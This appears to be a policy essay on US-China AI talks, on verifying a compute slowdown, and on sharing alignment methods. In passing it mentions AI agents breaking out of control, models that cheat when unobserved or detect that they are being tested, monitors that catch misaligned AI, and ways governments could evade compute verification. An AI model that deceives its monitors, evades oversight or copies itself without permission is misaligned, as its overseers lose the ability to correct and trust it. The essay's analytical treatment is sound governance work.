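The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

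Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived interest in US-China talks on AI. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing that May, the two leaders agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to share best practices so that "nonstate actors" couldn't get hold of powerful models. Both governments can guard against that danger without slowing their own developers.

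Bessent dismissed a slowdown on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." On 20 September, he led the American side in talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The talks were mainly about trade, but AI also came up, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. AI and trade are already being discussed together, which makes it harder to keep chip controls out of the talks.

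#### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the talks began, Trump said he didn't expect new guardrails. He wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said that was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both agreements from the Chinese side. The Americans call the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it the AI dialogue. On 28 September, according to Xinhua's Japanese service, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking with the United States in this format but insisted on a central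 role for the United Nations.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. That was still true in mid-November, when *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) also found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. He might have in mind a case like the OpenAI break-out. If those agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether anyone had sent them.

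#### Did the November dialogue take place?

Both governments had said what they wanted from the November round. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state media, listed three aims:

1. Agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
2. Decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.
3. Bring more countries into the discussion.

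Penalties for failing to report would go further than anything Washington has described. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and setting up the alert channel. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. The Chinese list doesn't contain one either.

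By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry for a date and was referred to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. There was still no separate date on 17 November. A week later, Abiri's opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met quietly or held the talks as part of the Shenzhen summit, but if the round was delayed, the two countries missed the first deadline they had set themselves.

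#### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement.

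The official Chinese account is more cautious. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Xinhua doesn't use the phrase "minimum guardrails". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's version doesn't mention an agreed safety mechanism either.

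Bessent described a more definite result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with this, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions. The safest reading is that the leaders agreed on a principle, which the Americans described in more detail than the Chinese did.

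On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

As far as the official accounts show, none of these meetings limited how capable a model either country may build or how much compute its developers may use. Their results cover warnings after an accident, testing methods and human control of weapons. Each could be useful during a race, and a working alert channel might build some of the trust that a slowdown would need. But both countries could honour all of them without slowing AI development.

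Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is still untested. Beijing has rejected an American plan that would slow China's chips and preserve America's lead, but Trump hasn't offered an equal limit, so Beijing hasn't publicly rejected one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

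## Could each side check that the other had slowed?

If the United States and China slowed by the same amount, China would get no closer to overtaking, and the objection would fail. But neither government has much reason to trust the other's promise to slow.

The checks needn't catch cheating immediately. They have to catch it before the cheat gains more than the honest side can afford to lose. Suppose the honest side keeps to an agreed pace, p, measured as a fraction of full speed, while the other secretly works at speed v. If the honest side takes T months to find out and respond, the cheat gains (v − p) × T months of progress. The agreement is safe for the honest side as long as

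(v − p) × T < R,

where R is its reserve, the number of months it can lose without falling dangerously behind.

The United States' reserve is roughly its lead. The table assumes that this lead is eight months and that Chinese labs could match the American pace at full speed.

| How China cheats | Agreed pace | Time the US has to notice and respond |
|---|---|---|
| All its labs work at full speed | Half speed | 16 months |
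| All its labs work at full speed | Complete halt | 8 months |
| A hidden project uses 1.5% of its chips | Complete halt | About 5½ years |

The last row extrapolates from Parrack's rough rule that research speed grows with about the square root of compute, so a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would run at about 12% of full speed. The rule may not hold for such a small project, but a few hidden chips clearly matter less than cheating by a whole industry. If the agreed pace were half speed, the hidden project would be slower than the labs that kept to the agreement.

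China has no lead that would give it time to respond if American companies cheated. It would fall further behind, and nobody knows how large the gap could get before the American advantage became decisive. Beijing therefore has reason to want faster detection than Washington does. Without chips and staff ready to restart, neither government could do much about the cheating it found.

Governments could combine several methods:

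| Method | What it can reveal | What the other side learns | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Customers and order sizes | Largely |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Little beyond their location | Yes |
| Taps on network cables | Banned work on a declared cluster | Very little, if the design works | In a year or two |
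| Inspectors inside companies | Banned training and research | Most of a company's methods | Yes, with permission |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the informant knows | Yes |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They divided the job into watching the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, but most of the proposals focus on monitored sites.

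New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. One company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too. Many of Huawei's AI chips come out defective, so a factory could hide good chips by reporting them as scrap. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch workers destroy them.

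Existing chips are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the sites of only 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do better. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because their sales records end with a false buyer. Epoch's estimate of the number smuggled into China has a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, and inspectors who started with that much uncertainty couldn't tell whether a declaration was complete.

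Satellite images help most with big sites, because their cooling equipment reveals them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* maps 96 of them, which together can draw more power than New York City does at its peak. But Epoch acknowledges, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could together provide a lot of compute, and that even a perfect map may not show who uses a site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. At full speed, they would need little more than a day to perform 10^24 operations, the most that one proposed treaty would allow for a training run.

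Investigators can also look for unexplained electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A government could keep that demand off the grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that. Each year's chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. If that continues, a 10 MW site will hold about ten times as much compute in five years as it does today.

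#### Could a government hide a cluster under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined hiding 100,000 H100 chips underwater. It found that power and cooling would be manageable. Maintenance would be the worst problem, because large training runs break down frequently and technicians often have to replug or clean parts by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour.

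A state could install enough spare equipment to work around the failures, but this would be expensive and cause long delays. Once the underwater cluster was running, heat sensors would probably miss it, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. The cluster would be easiest to spot during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure hull, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to cheat would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary factory.

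### Showing what a cluster is running

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they mainly need to know whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one (inference). This is hard to prove without handing over the model, the training methods or customers' conversations.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do it:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes through.
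2. The operator keeps the data and gives the inspectors only a signed "hash" of each piece. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data says.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator enters that data into a secure facility, which checks it, partly by repeating the computation, and gives the inspectors an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

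Random checks are effective because the operator can't know which records the inspectors will choose. If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Network taps are cheapest where a data centre connects to the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Chips inside the building exchange far more data, so taps there are harder to build. But if only the outside connections were tapped, inspectors could miss a secret training run whose operator carried the finished model out on a disk. An operator might also hide signals in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a special gateway to remove such hidden channels.

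The equipment for checking isn't ready. Alexander thought it would take one to two years (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Sceptics doubt that the first versions would withstand a government determined to defeat them, for example by extracting the secret keys from the chips or faking the work.

### Inspectors and informants

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that China and the United States don't have to wait for such equipment, because they could put inspectors inside each other's companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them, and read their messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could help the inspectors search them.

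Inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by satellite or cable tap, such as a ban on AI systems doing research unsupervised. Outside evaluators such as METR already do some of this work at Anthropic. But an American company would accept American evaluators it invited much more readily than officials from Beijing.

The loss of secrets would be severe. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets already leak, through staff who change jobs, published research, bribery and hacking. That is partly true, but official access would give China all of this information at once, along with details of how the companies guard their models. The United States would keep its advantage in chips but would probably lose the part of its lead that depends on better methods.

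AI Frontiers compares its plan to nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. Under New START, the last of those treaties, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could count AI chips the same way. Checking a training run is harder because inspectors need to know what the computation does, which the company wants to hide.

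Inspectors inside a company would also miss a secret laboratory elsewhere, so the two governments would still need informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Small projects would be harder to detect this way because they employ fewer people who might talk. Relying on informants may also favour China, since American engineers who expose a secret project probably have more legal protection than Chinese engineers. A government that learns of cheating from a spy may hesitate to produce the evidence, because that could expose the spy.

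### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Counting chips works less well as algorithms improve. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. A limit on computing that stops dangerous training today would therefore have to be one-ninth as high in two years to stop the same training. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. If another such discovery made dangerous AI possible on a few hundred chips, nobody could be sure of finding them all.

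AI systems that do research make checking harder. A data centre might pass every check for training while its models developed better algorithms for a later secret run. This could look much like serving customers to an inspector who sees only that the chips are running inference. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors examine the jobs that use the most compute, measure how much inference a company uses internally, and limit how long AI agents can work alone. These rules require inspectors or detailed records inside the company, so they expose far more than a chip count does.

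Automation also reduces the number of potential witnesses. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because secret research needs skilled people, who could reveal it. If ten engineers could run a project that used to need a thousand, far fewer people could report it.

### A treaty that would halt progress

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop countries from approaching superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades.

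It limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Additional training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10^23 operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban new models of that size. Companies could continue to run the models they already had.

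The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations. But if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. The treaty would therefore restrict research too. Companies could use only approved methods in the monitored training runs, and inspectors would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science but think the chip limits would fail without these restrictions.

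The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other countries could later join, with a technical body under it. The council would approve "challenge inspections", visits to suspicious sites. Since the draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions, either country might be able to block an inspection of itself, though a refusal would at least warn the other side that something was wrong. Each country would also keep using its own satellites and spies.

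Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking tools. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's project by other means. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty has to cover the whole world because they expect a halt by the United States and China alone to last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

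They don't expect governments to sign all this at once, so they propose a staged version that begins with confidence-building and openness about AI projects and adds restrictions as political support grows. Governments would give up little in the early stages, but those stages would also do little to slow anyone.

Scher and colleagues are frank about what the full treaty would cost:

- The United States would give up its lead in AI.
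- People would miss out on useful things that more capable AI could do.
- Inspections might leak sensitive information.
- Companies and financial markets would lose money.
- Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny.

If the United States let China catch up, it could no longer safely discover cheating eight months late. It would then have to rely on its larger stock of chips to speed up faster than China after the treaty collapsed. The treaty keeps existing chips in use, so a country that openly broke it could also move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay such a breakout by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose not to require this, to preserve the benefits of today's AI.

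They thought the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it in late 2025. They designed it for a halt that comes before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive checks. Amodei's warnings about self-improving AI suggest that this point is close or already past. The treaty's rules for training are still relevant, but they now look insufficient on their own.

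### Plan A, which would keep AI moving

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out an alternative called Plan A, a story running to 2040 that shows what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China slow AI enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but they allow progress for most of that time.

In *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, both countries first declare their computing facilities and pause new training, probably with checks that the chips are doing only inference. They then negotiate longer-term rules before moving their chips into licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's work. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using it to work on alignment.

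The plan avoids a long standstill, partly because agreements break down. New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and Alexander expects an AI treaty to fail eventually too. A long standstill would also give a hidden project more time to succeed. The plan assumes that the two governments can trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

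By the rough calculation above, such a project would take about five and a half years to make up an eight-month lead. The two figures are compatible because catching up isn't the same as gaining a decisive advantage. Both depend on finding nearly all the chips, including the smuggled ones. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

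Unlike most proposals, Plan A would require companies to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, though the data centres that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal, and outside researchers could spot dangerous methods. But anyone running a hidden cluster could also use the published methods. The plan is meant to limit this by slowing the search for better algorithms and relying on more chips for most progress. One commenter on the announcement thought that was too weak and wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all.

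The checks would be cheap. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The group still gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen.

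The main obstacle is the dispute over who would gain. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Better sensors can't settle it, but they could remove the excuse that no agreement could be checked.

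Governments could start preparing to verify a slowdown before they agree on who should be ahead. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and work with China on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Neither country mentioned counting chips or inspecting data centres in its published aims for the November round.

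## Which alignment work could be shared without helping a rival's capabilities?

If the two governments can't agree to slow down, or can't check that the other has done so, the United States could still try to make Chinese AI safer through a hand-over, which means deliberately giving a rival the methods that make AI systems aligned. If both countries will finish their systems regardless of who is ahead, this could be worth more than a delay. In the earlier example, halving the chance that the Chinese system is misaligned raised the value of racing from 0.27 to 0.47. But a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and sharing it would then reduce the American lead.

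Nobody has a complete alignment solution to share. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the world's leading AI scientists, in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. They have partial methods, and sharing some of these would help a rival's capabilities far more than sharing others.

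### What an alignment solution would contain

The table lists kinds of work roughly by how much sharing them would help a rival's capabilities, from least to most. The ratings are rough, and a particular method may not fit its row.

| Kind of work | What it reveals | How much it improves performance |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings, for example about how models go wrong | Only what anyone can already read | Nothing extra |
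| Evaluation tools, which test what a model can or will do | Test questions, and tricks for getting the best out of a model | A little, or more if developers train on the tests |
| Interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model | How the tools work, and sometimes how a model is built | Usually a little, occasionally a lot |
| Data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers | What the developer rewards | Moderately |
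| Training methods | Part of the developer's recipe | Often a lot |
| Staff knowledge of how to use all this | Most of the recipe, including what failed | A lot |
| Trained models | Everything the model can do | A lot, and immediately |

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains how sharing evaluation and interpretability work could help a rival's capabilities, even though this work only examines models. A developer could use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack. In a few cases, interpretability research has inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that reduced the hardware they needed without making them safer. Chinese developers who are short of chips want that kind of efficiency.

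At the other end of the table, sharing a whole trained model would give the recipient its abilities along with its alignment. Because the recipient would have the model's weights, it could retrain the model to remove the alignment and keep the abilities.

The work near the top mostly helps a developer notice problems, while the work near the bottom helps fix them. A test might show that a model cheats when it thinks nobody is watching, but to stop the cheating, the developer needs a training method, suitable data and staff who can tell whether the model has changed or only learned to hide the problem. The most useful work to share would therefore probably also reveal more about how the developer trains its models.

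### How a safety method made products better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. It has three steps:

1. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the second.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted a way to give machines goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. With less than an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

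Language models had a similar problem. A model trained only to predict text might respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred the outputs of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November.

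RLHF made the small model more likely to do what people asked, without giving it more knowledge than the large one. Doing what people ask is close to the definition of alignment, and it is also what customers pay for. The safety gain was less complete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained with RLHF are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get round their safeguards. RAND adds that RLHF works for any set of values. Raters can reward a model for supporting freedom and equality, or for following Communist Party ideology.

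Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Neither percentage has a standard unit, but if "2% more capable" meant the same gain as 2% more compute, Alexander's rule of thumb implies that sharing the technique would shorten the American lead by three to six days. That is a small loss for a substantial gain in safety.

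RLHF might well have failed this test in 2022, because it did so much to make models useful. But officials would have to apply the test before anyone knew the numbers. In 2017, when RLHF was used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, there was little hint that it would help produce ChatGPT.

### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of what rivals could safely share. They began with the reasons rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Some dangers cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. Some projects, like the International Space Station, cost more than one country wants to pay. Rivals may also want to know enough about each other to avoid starting a war by mistake. A country that leads in a technology may also share some of it because it is better off if its rival has it too.

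Against these benefits they set four risks:

- Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It might help the rival more than the leader, so that the rival catches up.
- It might expose other secrets. For example, two countries studying how AI could attack computer networks might have to describe their own networks.
- It might give the rival an opportunity to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

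They then rated four areas of safety research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
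| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They judged verification and protocols the most suitable for cooperation, though they didn't think rivals should avoid the other two.

**Verification methods** check claims, such as how much compute a training run used, and can do so without teaching anyone to build better AI. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Governments are also more likely to trust a tool they helped design. But designing a check built into a chip may require discussing how the chip works, and one side might secretly add a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

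**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. The main drawback is that countries and companies sometimes use international standards to favour themselves.

**Shared infrastructure** includes software and computing clusters. A cluster set aside for safety experiments could also be used to train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Simple testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, carries much less risk.

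Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival's capabilities, because the techniques evaluators use to find the most a model can do can also make it do more. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. Tests for dangerous biological or hacking skills also contain specialist knowledge that a government wouldn't want to share. Rivals could work together on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers. Early trials suggest that one side could also run a test in a secure system without seeing the other side's test data.

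The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they compare only the risks of cooperating in each area, not the benefits. The four areas also leave out methods for training a model to be aligned, which would be the main part of a hand-over. Better verification would help two governments keep an agreement to slow down, and shared protocols might make developers more careful, but neither would give a Chinese developer a method for aligning a powerful system.

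Monitoring systems watch an AI and step in if it misbehaves. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could evaluate these systems together without the risks of jointly evaluating the models themselves. Good monitoring wouldn't make a model aligned, but it might catch a misaligned one before it did much damage.

### Could better brakes make a rival more dangerous?

Even if China learned nothing about capabilities from a shared alignment method, the method could increase the danger. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI became more reliable, the Chinese armed forces might trust it with jobs they now reserve for people, which would make China a stronger competitor. A military system that was slightly safer but still unreliable might also start a crisis, and an accident in China could do damage beyond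 its borders.

This argument depends on how much more China would use the technology. Suppose a method makes each use of AI 25% less likely to cause an accident. Total accidents then fall only if use rises by less than a third. If use doubled, accidents would rise by 50%.

#### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced the same problem with permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union, since both countries wanted to prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

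American officials later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan. According to RAND, they feared that firmer control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher level of readiness, increasing the overall risk. Past dealings between American and Soviet specialists had also made sharing easier. American specialists had no such history with their counterparts in China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. RAND therefore wants American and Chinese experts to start talking now, even if they have nothing important to exchange yet.

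An alignment method would be harder to share safely than a PAL because it could also make a rival's models more capable. RLHF made language models much more useful, whereas a PAL only locks a nuclear weapon and doesn't make it more powerful. An alignment method for a frontier model would also be harder to explain in outline, because developers would need to know how to fit it into their own training.

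The Pakistan case is a better guide to military AI than to the race between developers. Shared safety work wouldn't do much to speed up a company that already works as fast as its chips allow, but it could lead an army that has held back from using AI out of distrust to use far more of it. Distrust may not be the main obstacle in China, though, where CNAS thought the models' energy use and slow responses had prevented wide military deployment.

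#### Why share anyway?

Rendall and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the PALs, arguing that every country has a reason to spread alignment solutions because none benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. They think sharing would also show that the United States wanted to avoid a race. They expect other countries to adopt a solution that one country shares, although that depends on the recipients being willing and able to use it.

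*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that working together can reduce hostility between companies and give each a stake in the others' safety. In Armstrong's model, less enmity lets the leader take more care. If sharing had the same effect on governments, it could make American AI safer as well as Chinese AI.

RAND accepts that unsafe Chinese AI would threaten Americans, and that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods eventually, so keeping a method secret may only delay them. But it thought that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress became much faster, and Amodei says that AI progress has since become much faster. This makes a short lead more valuable, but it also gives Chinese developers less time to find alignment methods themselves.

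The case for sharing is strongest for methods that prevent a powerful AI system from escaping control. Such a method would be worth giving to China even if it made Chinese AI somewhat more useful, if losing control of AI would be much worse than facing a stronger competitor. RAND's warning applies better to methods that make today's AI dependable enough for weapons or power grids, where an accident would be serious but would not cause human extinction.

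RAND would focus on less technical subjects. American and Chinese officials could compare their rules for managing risk, agree on "red lines" that would show a model had become too dangerous, or discuss how to run a safety institute. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required companies to report some incidents, so Americans might learn from them. RAND admits that these exchanges could also make it safer for a rival to develop AI faster, but they would reveal fewer technical secrets.

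### What researchers already share

Researchers mostly share alignment work by publishing it openly, so they don't choose who benefits. Chinese developers can read the original RLHF papers and download the same testing software as anyone else.

American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had kept that position, though their figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. Most American safety papers had no foreign author.

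Some of this exchange has clearly advanced AI capabilities. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. That was ordinary AI research rather than safety work, but it shows how much a shared laboratory can contribute to frontier AI.

#### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security, discusses shared worries about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons.

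*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI. Agreeing that a risk exists is also much easier than agreeing to share ways to reduce it.

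Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommended bringing more technical experts into the unofficial talks, including staff from American national laboratories such as Sandia, where they work. That would help participants find practical solutions, but the experts best able to explain an alignment method would also have the most secrets to reveal by accident.

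*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current effort. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed that researchers urgently need tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

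The consensus describes much safety research as an "area of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. It puts some risk evaluations in this category and cites Bucknall and colleagues, although they were warier about evaluations than about verification or protocols. The two papers may be referring to different evaluations. The consensus makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover many of the training methods that a hand-over would need. Because it only lists problems to work on, Chinese developers could learn from it where American researchers see gaps, but not how to fill them.

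#### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan wants governments to share more than this without waiting for a treaty. In his approach, "AI safety in parallel", neither side's precautions depend on the other's. The two countries would still tell each other about new threats and good ways to detect and reduce them. They would discuss sensitive subjects in the official dialogue and the rest in unofficial ones.

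Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable results of talks between the US and China would be sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as designing a pathogen or deliberately evading human control. If the details would help China build those abilities, experts could discuss their general approach instead. China could explain how it registers and tests models and writes technical standards. Sheehan wouldn't copy the Chinese system, parts of which conflict with American free speech, but he thinks it shows that regulators can keep changing detailed rules without dramatically slowing innovation. He also expects some safety breakthroughs to come from China.

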